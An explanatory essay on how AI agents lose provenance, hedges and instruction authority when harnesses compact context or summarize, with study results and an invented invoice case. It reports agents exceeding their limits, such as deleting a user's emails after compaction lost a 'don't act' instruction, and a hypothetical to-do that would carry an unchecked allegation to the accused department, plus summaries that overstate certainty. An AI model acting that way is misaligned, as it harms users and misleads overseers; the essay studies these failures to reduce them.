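# How AI agents lose track of where their information came from when they summarize, compress context or delegate

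## What a source label is and how an agent's transcript carries it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around the model replaces old text with summaries. It also often gives parts of the task to other agents, which send back short reports. A shortened text can keep a claim but lose the information about who made it, how the agent got it, whether anyone checked it, and what the agent may do based on it. A source label is whatever attaches that information to the claim. Provenance is the claim's full history, from its origin through every step that gave it its present form. Ordinary summarizing can remove labels even when there is no attacker.

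### How an agent runs

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. The model only turns text into more text, and the harness does the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between calls to the model. This code runs the tools, formats their output and puts together the next prompt.

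*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Codex puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls.

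Within this loop, Codex builds each new prompt by appending to an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. Whatever the agent has read therefore stays in the prompt, word for word and in order, as long as it fits in the context window.

The transcript stops fitting when it fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which describes another coding agent, gives two options. The harness can start an empty conversation, or it can compact the old one by replacing the older turns with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish the working context, which the model sees, from the session history, the full transcript that the harness keeps outside the prompt. A label can therefore be missing from the working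 context but still be in the session history.

### What the transcript labels for free

Take an invented case. A company has an agent reconcile supplier invoices with payments. After an hour the transcript contains four items that bear on one supplier:

- an unsigned email alleging that the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing;
- the result of a ledger query, with three payments to the supplier just under the limit above which a manager must approve;
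- the model's own guess that someone split the payments on purpose;
- the user's instruction not to contact suppliers without asking first.

Sources are hard to mix up in the raw transcript because every message automatically carries a role. This field "specifies the source of each message", according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from whoever built the application, "user" input from the end user, "assistant" text that the model generated, and "tool" the output of a program. The application, not the model, sets this field, so careless wording by the model cannot relabel its own guess as the user's instruction.

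Tool output comes with more information about its source. Codex stores each call as an item with the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identifier, and stores the result under the same identifier. The three payments can therefore be matched to the query that found them, and the email to the mailbox search that found it. File names and folders help too. Anthropic points out that a file called test_utils.py suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another among a program's core logic. The original wording also helps, because it includes any "I heard" or "as far as I know" from the writer and shows that the email is unsigned.

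These free labels are incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor, the logs never included timestamps. An email usually has its date in the text, but the message that contains it may have none. Roles are also coarse. OpenAI describes "user" as covering both end users' input and, as a catch-all, data that the model should have, and Codex files a description of the current working folder under it, so a "user" message is not always something a person typed. The format also links a tool result to its call, but doesn't link the model's guess to the email and the ledger rows that prompted it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a trace makes the pieces of a run available for inspection, while provenance also requires the relations between them.

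### The parts of a label

"Where did this come from?" is really several questions, and a rewrite can keep the answer to one while dropping the others.

A claim's origin is who or what produced it, and its route is how it traveled from there. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how research agents treat their sources, calls a report "testimony" if it comes from someone who established the fact directly and "hearsay" if it passed through at least one intermediary who did not. "A colleague told me" could describe either, so a label that names only the last speaker is incomplete. Many languages have grammar that requires speakers to mark how they know what they assert.

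The time in a source label covers both when the source made the claim and when the agent obtained it. A ledger query result that was right at 10 a.m. may be wrong by noon if a bookkeeper posts a correction.

A hedge conveys how sure someone was, whereas verification status records whether anyone checked. The sender of the kickback email, for example, writes with complete assurance, but nobody has looked into the allegation. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies models that approve or refuse other agents' actions, and gives them notes that differ only in verification status. One note marks a claim of authorization as unverified, another marks it as verified, and a third reads simply "this action is authorized". The third note is ambiguous because someone may have checked the claim and seen no need to mention it, or nobody may have checked and the "unverified" mark may have been lost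 along the way.

Authority is what a source entitles the agent to do, and it depends on how the agent uses the information. In an example from Zhan, Guo and colleagues' *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), an agent can rely on a calendar tool to establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. OpenAI builds a default ranking into the roles. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

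Claims are independent only in relation to one another, so a label that describes a single claim can't establish its independence. Jiao and colleagues imagine an agent that finds several web pages dating a town's founding to 1204, all of which trace back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Each page has an origin and an address, but the agent needs to know that the pages share the same original source.

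Fully labelled, the four items from the invoice case look like this:

| | Kickback email | Three payments | Split on purpose | No contact without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | unknown sender | company ledger | the model | the user |
| Route | shared mailbox, found by the agent's search | the agent's own query | inference from the payments, after reading the email | typed to the agent |
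| Time | sent March 4, read May 6 | as of May 6, 10:14 | May 6, 10:16 | May 6, 9:02, still in force |
| Hedge | none | none | "possibly" | none |
| Verification status | unchecked | matches the ledger; nobody has compared it with bank statements | unchecked | direct from the user |
| Authority | a reason to look further | the agent may state the amounts as booked | the agent may offer it to the user as a guess | binding until the user changes it |
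| Independence | unknown; the sender may have seen the same payments | does not rest on the email | rests on the payments and perhaps the email | does not apply |

And here they are as one unlabelled sentence:

> The supplier pays kickbacks, had three payments split to stay under the approval limit, and must not be contacted.

The sentence keeps every topic, but it gives an anonymous allegation and a model's guess the same weight as a ledger entry, and they appear to support each other. It distorts the user's instruction most. The user told the agent not to contact any supplier without asking first. The sentence turns this into a flat ban on contacting one supplier, which reads like a precaution taken because of the fraud. An agent that later dropped the fraud theory might reasonably drop the ban too.

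### A standard scheme for provenance

Before language-model agents existed, engineers already had a vocabulary for describing where information came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, developed a scheme called PROV, and *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic notions. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with a history, such as a dataset or a single claim. An activity uses existing entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

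The worked example is a newspaper chart of crime figures. An analyst combined a government dataset with a list of regions, then drew the chart from the combined data. A blogger who suspects an error follows the links backward, finds nothing wrong with the analyst's steps, and arrives at the government dataset, which is missing data from one zip code. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the analyst draws a new chart whose provenance points to it.

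The invoice case fits the same scheme. In slightly simplified PROV notation, part of it reads:

```
wasAttributedTo(email, unknownSender)
used(query, ledger)
wasGeneratedBy(payments, query)
used(summarizing, email)
used(summarizing, payments)
wasAssociatedWith(summarizing, model)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarizing)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, email)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, payments)
```

Read from the bottom up, these lines trace the summary as a whole back to an unknown sender and a ledger, but they don't show which sentence is based on the email. Showing that would require treating each claim as a separate entity.

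Derivation is also a loose relation. In PROV, one thing is derived from another whenever it is at least partly due to it, which is a weaker relation than evidence. Wang and colleagues stress this difference, noting that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The kickback email may well have prompted the guess that the payments were split deliberately. If so, it belongs in the history of that guess, but it provides very little evidence about who split which payment.

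A claim's provenance gives readers a way to check the claim and a place to look when something seems wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. The blogger could trace the crime chart back to a government dataset, and the chart was still wrong. The town may really date from 1204, whether or not a forum post says so, and the supplier may really pay kickbacks.

Provenance is also different from confidence. If a summary gives the kickback claim a probability of 60 percent, that number could come from one good witness, three bad ones, or the model's general sense of how such stories turn out. If the sender later withdraws the allegation, the agent needs the source label to tell whether to change the number and which claims to revisit.

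### What a rewrite can do to a label

Any shortened text that replaces the experience behind it is a handoff, whether the next reader is another agent or the same one an hour later. At a handoff, a claim and its label can meet five fates. Here they are for the kickback email:

| Outcome | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Label preserved | "An unsigned email alleges that the supplier pays kickbacks. Nobody has checked this." |
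| Label weakened | "According to an email, the supplier pays kickbacks." |
| Label detached from its claim | "The supplier pays kickbacks. Three payments fell just under the limit. Some points are unconfirmed." |
| Label lost, claim survives | "The supplier pays kickbacks." |
| Claim and label both omitted | Nothing about kickbacks. |

The categories follow, with small changes, the rubric Hu used to grade summaries and memory notes containing an unverified claim of authorization. In that rubric, a label is weakened if only the attribution or a soft request to confirm remains. The rubric has no separate grade for detachment, but Hu shows an example, a note that declares an action authorized and then adds, as a separate remark, that verification is not available. The distinctions are workable, since two strong models largely agreed when they graded the outputs independently, without knowing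 which component had written them. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for summaries and 0.87 for memory notes.

Zhan and colleagues sort results more coarsely, by whether a stored memory omits the claim, preserves its authority or implies more authority than the source had. They too keep omission separate. This matters because one of the 49 combinations of model and memory system they tested avoided inflating any claim's authority only by dropping all 350 claims.

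A lost source label is harder to notice than lost information. An agent that has forgotten the three payments has nothing to use in their place, so it can run the query again when it needs them. But if it has lost only the label, it still has a complete, usable sentence, and nothing in that sentence suggests that it needs checking.

Zhan and colleagues describe one history in which the user states that they live in Seattle and another in which a third party reports it. Suppose that both end up as the same stored memory, "The user lives in Seattle". An agent that relies on this memory alone must make the same decision in both cases. But updating the user's profile is permissible only in the first case, so the agent will get one of them wrong. Even a more capable agent can't avoid this unless it can go back to the record or ask.

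Forgetting also does harm. An agent that drops the instruction about suppliers may well email one, and nothing in its notes will show that the instruction is missing. But a reviewer can catch that kind of loss by listing what was in the original and checking what is still there. A summary that has lost its labels would pass the same check. The one-sentence version of the invoice case would pass because it still includes every item on the list: kickbacks, three payments, deliberate splitting and no contact with the supplier.

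## How context compaction works and what the summary mixes together

A harness usually compacts an agent's history when it reaches a certain number of tokens, so compaction can happen at any point in the work, including halfway through checking a claim.

### One compaction, step by step

After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. Once the count reaches it, the harness keeps part of the transcript word for word and sends the rest to a summarizer, which is usually the same model working from a different prompt. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write this step as a recurrence, followed by the context from which the agent continues:

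```
M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t)
X_t = P ⊕ M_t ⊕ R_t
```

- t numbers the compactions in a run, starting from 1.
- P is the fixed prompt, meaning the system prompt and the task instruction. The harness never shortens it.
- H_t is the history since the previous compaction, including messages, tool calls and tool outputs.
- R_t is the agent's most recent action and its result, which the harness keeps word for word.
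- M_t is the new summary and M_{t-1} the previous one. M_0 is empty.
- C is the compressor, the summarizing model together with its prompt.
- X_t is the text that the agent sees afterwards, and ⊕ means putting one text after another.

From then on, M_t is all the agent can see of H_t. The next compaction also starts from M_t, so a label missing from one summary won't be in the next unless the agent comes across the source again.

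In the invoice case, P holds the system prompt and the request to reconcile invoices with payments. If the user sent the instruction about suppliers later, as a separate message, it belongs to H_1, along with the kickback email, the ledger result and the model's guess about split payments.

Harnesses differ in what they keep after compaction. Min and Chen's setup preserves the task instruction. OpenCode, which Salle and colleagues used, starts a fresh context with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request survives only if the summary restates it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restores up to five recent files along with definitions of skills and tool servers, according to *auto compaction*, an unofficial description.

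The transcript still shows the role behind each message when the summarizer reads it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints a prompt from Anthropic's documentation along with its transcript layout, which gives each message one line and starts the line with the role in brackets. The prompt calls for anything that would help to continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention sources. Under the prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the summarizer must keep each fact, preference and instruction attached to the person it came from when several people write to the agent. But that rule covers only people, so it doesn't separate a tool's output from the model's own conclusions.

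Compaction returns a single text, and the harness has to give it a role. Claude Code puts it in a user message. OpenClaw does the same with the old summary when feeding it into the next compaction. LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, documentation for a gateway that passes requests to different model providers, describes inserting the summary as a system prefix. So the kickback email, which entered the transcript as tool output with no authority, can return inside a user or system message. Min and Chen mention that an agent called Hermes counters this by putting a notice before every summary that tells the model to treat it as background and not as active instructions.

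### Many messages, one voice

OpenClaw's prompt requires five headings. Here is an invented summary of the invoice case that follows them, with a third column that the agent would not see:

| Heading | Entry in the summary | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Treat the three payments as split to avoid approval | the model's guess |
| Open TODOs | Report the kickbacks to the head of purchasing | the summarizer, after reading the unsigned email |
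| Constraints/Rules | Do not contact suppliers without asking | the user |
| Pending user asks | Reconcile supplier invoices with payments | the user |
| Exact identifiers | Payments 4471, 4486 and 4502 | the ledger query |

In the transcript, most of the third column came from roles, tool names and call identifiers. The summary has no fields for them. Its headings sort entries by what the agent will use them for, so a rule under "Constraints/Rules" might come from the user or a web page, or the summarizer might have added it as a precaution. The harness can still record that the whole text is a summary, but not where each line came from.

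The to-do is the most dangerous entry, because nobody asked the agent to report anything and the email accuses someone in purchasing. An agent that carried out the to-do would take an anonymous allegation to the accused person's own department, while appearing to work through its assigned tasks.

### Variants in current use

The most common form of compaction is a written summary. *The Compaction Cliff* (2026), a blog post, describes it as the default in Codex CLI. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an API that can write the summary on the server, either on request or at a token threshold. Developers can also write their own summarizer. They can keep recent turns word for word, but they have to set this up. They can also replace the default summarization prompt with one that asks for sources.

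Clearing old tool outputs removes text without rewriting it. In Salle and colleagues' version, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder, but leaves the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar service, which can also clear old blocks of the model's reasoning. Clearing has nearly the opposite effect on labels to summarizing. The agent loses the three ledger rows but still sees the query that found them, so it can run the query again. The weakness is that the model's earlier comments can remain after their evidence is gone. If it wrote "these payments look split" before the harness cleared the rows, that sentence stays in the assistant role, correctly labelled as the model's own.

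OpenAI's API returns an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning and, according to OpenAI's compaction guide, is "not intended to be human-interpretable". In a sample response in OpenAI's API reference, the user's message appears intact, still in the user role, followed by the encrypted item. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* describes the same split between user messages and one opaque item for everything else. This preserves both the wording and the role of the instruction about suppliers. In the automatic mode, however, OpenAI's guide allows developers to drop everything before the latest compaction item, which would include the user's messages.

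A developer can only check whether the encrypted item still separates the email from the ledger by questioning the model afterwards. This problem can also affect safety testing. *Compaction*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists an automatic setting that tries the provider's own compaction first and falls back on a written summary. An evaluator who wants to inspect the labels would have to choose the written summary.

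### What the summarizer adds

Min and Chen studied how much of a summary comes from the agent's work and how much the summarizer adds. They collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories or documentation of agent systems such as Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They left out Claude Code because its prompt isn't public. Twenty-one of the prompts call for decisions or next steps. To write these, the summarizer has to work out where the task should go, which isn't in any tool output.

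They then ran an agent on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands for simulated people through simulated apps. The agent used the model GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenClaw's compressor, and attempted each task three times. An entry in a summary counted as supported if a tool output or the previous summary established it. A judge model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, scored every entry, and those below 0.5 counted as unsupported:

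| Section of the summary | Share without a source | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open TODOs | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints/Rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

The pattern is plausible, but the high figures don't mean that the summarizer made up most of the to-dos and requests. About half of the 1,384 pending requests are probably copies of the user's task instruction, which OpenClaw automatically puts first among the pending requests in each of the 667 summaries. The instruction doesn't count as a source here because the agent can still see it after compaction.

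Jev also misses many sources. To check it, Min and Chen had language models annotate 300 decisions and to-dos under a written protocol. Jev recognized only 64.2 percent of the entries that had a source, so they call their shares of unsourced entries upper bounds. Their published percentages imply that the annotators found no source for about 18 percent of the sample, while Jev would have flagged about 46 percent as unsourced. Roughly two thirds of those flagged entries did have a source. Even the 18 percent figure suggests that a typical summary contains one or two unsourced decisions or to-dos.

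The definition also has the opposite problem. It counts the previous summary as a source, so a guess in one summary can count as supported in the next.

Min and Chen also traced failures back from the failed check to the action responsible. They excluded nine of the 44 failed runs because the benchmark's own solution to that scenario was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Tool outputs supported four of those entries, contradicted three and gave no support for 22. In 15 runs, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. One user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

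The 35 failures aren't independent, since nine came from a single scenario. Counting each pattern once per scenario gives 15 of 19. The lack of a comparison with successful runs is a more serious gap. An agent that relies on its summary will also carry out summary entries when it succeeds, so the count doesn't measure how often those entries cause failure.

### Pruning the summary

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Min and Chen removed the unsupported entries. Their method, source-judged compaction, splits the compressor's usual summary into entries. A keyword search then finds passages in the tool outputs related to each entry. Jev receives all the entries with those passages, the task instruction, the latest interaction and the previous summary, and scores each entry. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both the agent and the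 next compaction receive the pruned summary.

They tested this on 168 AppWorld tasks and 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email. Their main measure was the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs:

| | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
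| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning helped in all four settings, though the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. Average single-run success, however, rose in only three settings, by 1.1 to 5.3 points, and fell by one point in the fourth. Jev cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. When the compressor judged its own summaries instead, results improved in one setting and got worse in the other three.

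Pruning seems more likely to help by making the agent rely on the user's own words than by removing falsehoods, since unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6 versus 92.2 percent in the annotations). In one task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the meditation line when it should have changed the answer to "no". It failed in two of three runs with this entry and succeeded in all three without it.

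Min and Chen did not test keeping such entries and labeling them as the summarizer's own. Deletion suits their setup because each task is a single instruction that the agent sees in full after every compaction, so it can work out the plan again, whereas a label helps only if the agent takes it into account. But deletion can also remove useful reasoning. On one AppWorld task, Jev pruned a correct note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

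Deletion does more harm in longer tasks. In the invoice case, pruning would rightly remove the to-do about reporting kickbacks. It might also remove the guess that someone split the payments, which is a reasonable lead as long as the agent knows it is a guess. It could even remove the user's instruction about suppliers, since only tool outputs and the previous summary count as sources. Min and Chen acknowledge that conversations with several user messages would need a different rule. For longer tasks, it seems better to label plans and guesses and delete only entries that reword or add to the user's request, though their experiments don't settle this.

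### How often user instructions survive

Wang and colleagues studied "side constraints", which are user instructions about how to do a task that stay in force as the work goes on. They first ran an experiment modeled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. An agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

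Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 whose summaries lost it. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues planted 15 constraints in long histories of chat, tool use and online research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long and had the constraint in the first user message. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the new context still stated the constraint. On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived.

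That average covers results from 0 to 98 percent and gives equal weight to 24 combinations of compaction method and type of history. Two of the methods write no summary, and both lost almost everything. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens. The combinations with written summaries average about 23 percent. GPT-5.4-mini did best with a prompt from the coding agent Pi that has a heading for constraints and preferences. It kept 98 percent in research histories and 88 percent in tool use, but only 7 percent in chats. Each chat history joined more than 100 separate conversations on average, so a summarizer could easily have assumed that an instruction from the first one no longer applied, although the instruction said it applied to the rest of the session.

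The methods also did poorly on constraints that nobody had planted. Wang and colleagues took 126 such constraints from real GitHub issues, along with the transcripts of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints.

A constraint that survives compaction may no longer be identified as the user's. The judge checked whether a reader could recover the instruction from the new context, but not whether the reader could tell that the user had given it, so a rule with no stated source would count as a success.

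Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the role labels before compaction can merge them. A small model reads only the user's messages as they arrive and copies lasting instructions into a separate list, which the harness appends to every summary. In the tests with planted constraints, the list kept 90 to 95 percent of them.

### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

Salle and colleagues found that such losses mostly don't ruin long tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness on three benchmarks. The agents had to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild programs from their behavior and documentation (ProgramBench), and train small language models (PostTrainBench).

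One series of runs varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction was frequent. Gemini rarely reached the threshold, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of compaction.

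Another series of tests compared the ordinary summary with four alternatives: clearing old tool outputs, saving the full history to a file, removing old reasoning before summarizing, and having a smaller model write the summary. None of them reliably beat the ordinary summary, and the last two lowered some models' PaperBench scores by up to 20 points. The tests were small, with three papers, two programs and six training tasks, usually run twice per setting, so they are stronger evidence against a collapse in performance than against a moderate decline.

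Salle and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that, in these benchmarks, the goal stays fixed and the agent's work is saved in files on disk. An agent that forgets what it has written can reopen the file.

Rules are different because they may exist only in the conversation. ProgramBench's opening message forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. Although the summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of these three rules on average, and later summaries left out more. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The benchmark's score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, which doesn't depend on whether the agent still has the rules.

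In 44 real coding sessions with human users, summaries preserved 81 percent of 269 constraints, far more than 17 percent, but the two studies counted different things. Many of the 269 constraints described the product itself. Summaries lost only 6 percent of the requirements for features, compared with 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of limits on what to change. "Do not contact suppliers without asking" is the kind of instruction that summaries lose more often.

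Whether these losses lead to misconduct is less clear. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, the figures were 29 and 19 percent, counting only constraints that came up again. Salle and colleagues found that chance could explain both differences. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction. The inbox experiment gives stronger evidence of a causal link because it changed only whether the agent saw the instruction again, but it tested one model on one kind of task.

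A good score after compaction shows that the summary and the files together held enough for the agent to finish. It is evidence about source labels only if the grader checks for mistakes that a lost label would cause. AppWorld partly does this, because it fails a run that sends the wrong movie titles. A grader for the invoice task might compare only totals. The agent could then get full marks for matching every invoice to its payment, even if its final message also told the user as fact that the supplier pays kickbacks.

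## Why a summary keeps the claim and drops the hedge or the source

An agent can turn an anonymous allegation into a statement of fact just by cutting words such as "an anonymous source alleged that" to shorten a sentence, as an editor might. It doesn't have to invent anything.

### One sentence under a tightening word limit

Suppose the summarizer starts from a full sentence about the kickback email and has less room for it at each attempt:

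| Words | Text | What the latest cut removed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | An unsigned email that the agent found in the shared mailbox alleges that the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing, and nobody has checked this. | nothing yet |
| 14 | An unsigned email alleges that the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing (unchecked). | how the agent found the email |
| 12 | According to an email, the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing. | that the email is unsigned and the claim unchecked |
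| 8 | The supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing. | the email |
| 4 | The supplier pays kickbacks. | who receives the money |

The claim itself stays whole until the last line. Every earlier cut comes out of the source label.

Grammar makes those cuts easy. In "an unsigned email alleges that the supplier pays kickbacks", the last four words form a complete sentence, so a summarizer can delete everything before them. Deleting those four words instead would leave a useless fragment. Hedges such as "possibly" and "reportedly" are even easier to delete.

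The word limit doesn't force this outcome. "Unsigned email alleges supplier kickbacks, unchecked" takes six words, two fewer than the version that has lost its source altogether. But a summarizer needs a reason to spend words on the label, and the usual goal doesn't supply one. In idealized form, the goal is:

```
minimize length(S)   subject to   score(S) ≥ q
```

Here S is the summary, score(S) measures how well the agent does its task with that summary, and q is the lowest acceptable score. If removing the label doesn't change the score, the label only makes the summary longer.

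No deployed summarizer solves this equation, but developers judge compression methods on similar grounds. In *FACTWASH*, a paper on a tool for checking what agents write to memory, Kwon (2026) points out that developers optimize these methods for task accuracy, speed and token count. A method that keeps an answer and drops who gave it does well on all three.

Kwon also offers more direct evidence that models treat the claim as the content and the rest as phrasing. Two models were given pairs of source texts and stored memories, and asked whether each memory would mislead a later reader. Of 20 memories that a human labeller had judged misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not flag 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag 10. They gave explanations such as "preserves the key information". The models might have caught more if the question had been better worded.

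### Certainty rises even without a word limit

Brevity isn't the whole explanation, because models can drop hedges even when they are only asked to paraphrase. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. For the scientific sentences, the paraphrase expressed a different degree of certainty from the original in 38 to 64 percent of cases. Most models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for a finding, and a small Qwen model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease outright. Differences in length didn't fully account for the effect.

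GPT-5.4-mini judged which text sounded more certain. It matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator did, although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

Larger models also change the certainty of claims, but not always in the same direction. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 56 percent of them and raised it in 32 percent. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46 percent but raised it in only 15 percent, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. In tests on whole abstracts, which included summarizing, all five of the original models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated that measurement against human judgments.

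Summaries can make a claim broader as well as more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as broader if it turned a result about a specified group into a general statement, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a description into advice. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

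When ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B summarized 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with broad conclusions rose by 45 to 73 percentage points. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by three of the other systems as in expert-written summaries. All ten models tested are now old, so these rates are dated. Changing the past tense to the present matters for agents because it removes the time from a source label. For example, "the payments were under the limit in March" becomes "the payments are under the limit".

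Isch, Dörr and colleagues found that causal claims can change in a similar way. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), summaries by five models could remove hedges and claim causation where the article had reported only an association. According to the group's project page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, models can also change a summary to suit the user's beliefs.

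The three studies' results seem to conflict on whether prompting helps. Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Isch and colleagues found that a prompt for caution reduced the overstatement. Belem and colleagues tried instructions to preserve meaning and to avoid unsupported content, but the rewrites still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When they added an explicit instruction to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became roughly equal, but about 40 percent of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

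One explanation that fits all three is that a model may not treat a dropped hedge as an inaccuracy, so its instructions have to mention hedges explicitly. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies used different models and measures. They also conflict on temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. The lowest setting was associated with much less broadening in Peters and Chin-Yee's data but with more distortion of certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests.

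Researchers don't yet know why models lean toward certainty. Belem and colleagues checked whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest two other causes, which they did not test. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or training on human preferences may have rewarded decisive answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible cause, since the models it tested rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or experts did.

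### What no later step can recover

The argument about the two Seattle histories can be put in general form in one line. Let h₁ and h₂ be two histories that contain the same claim from different sources, let C be the summarizer, and let g be anything that happens afterwards:

```
if C(h₁) = C(h₂), then g(C(h₁)) = g(C(h₂))
```

If g involves chance, as a language model's output usually does, then the two sides have the same probabilities.

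Most summaries fall between keeping every label and keeping none. Information theory covers these cases with a standard result, the data-processing inequality. Write L for the true source label, H for the history, S for the summary and A for the agent's later action. Suppose that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

```
L → H → S → A
I(L; A) ≤ I(L; S) ≤ I(L; H)
```

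The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. An agent's action can't reflect more about the label than the summary contained, and the summary can't contain more than the history did. Rereading the summary or passing it to a better model adds no information about the label.

Suppose a history labels every claim as verified or unverified, and half of the claims are verified. The labels then carry one bit per claim. A summarizer drops the label from 60 percent of the claims, equally often for both kinds, and nothing else in its wording reveals a claim's status. The summary then carries 0.4 bits per claim. A later agent can read the status of 40 percent of the claims from their labels and has to guess the rest, so at best it is right 70 percent of the time.

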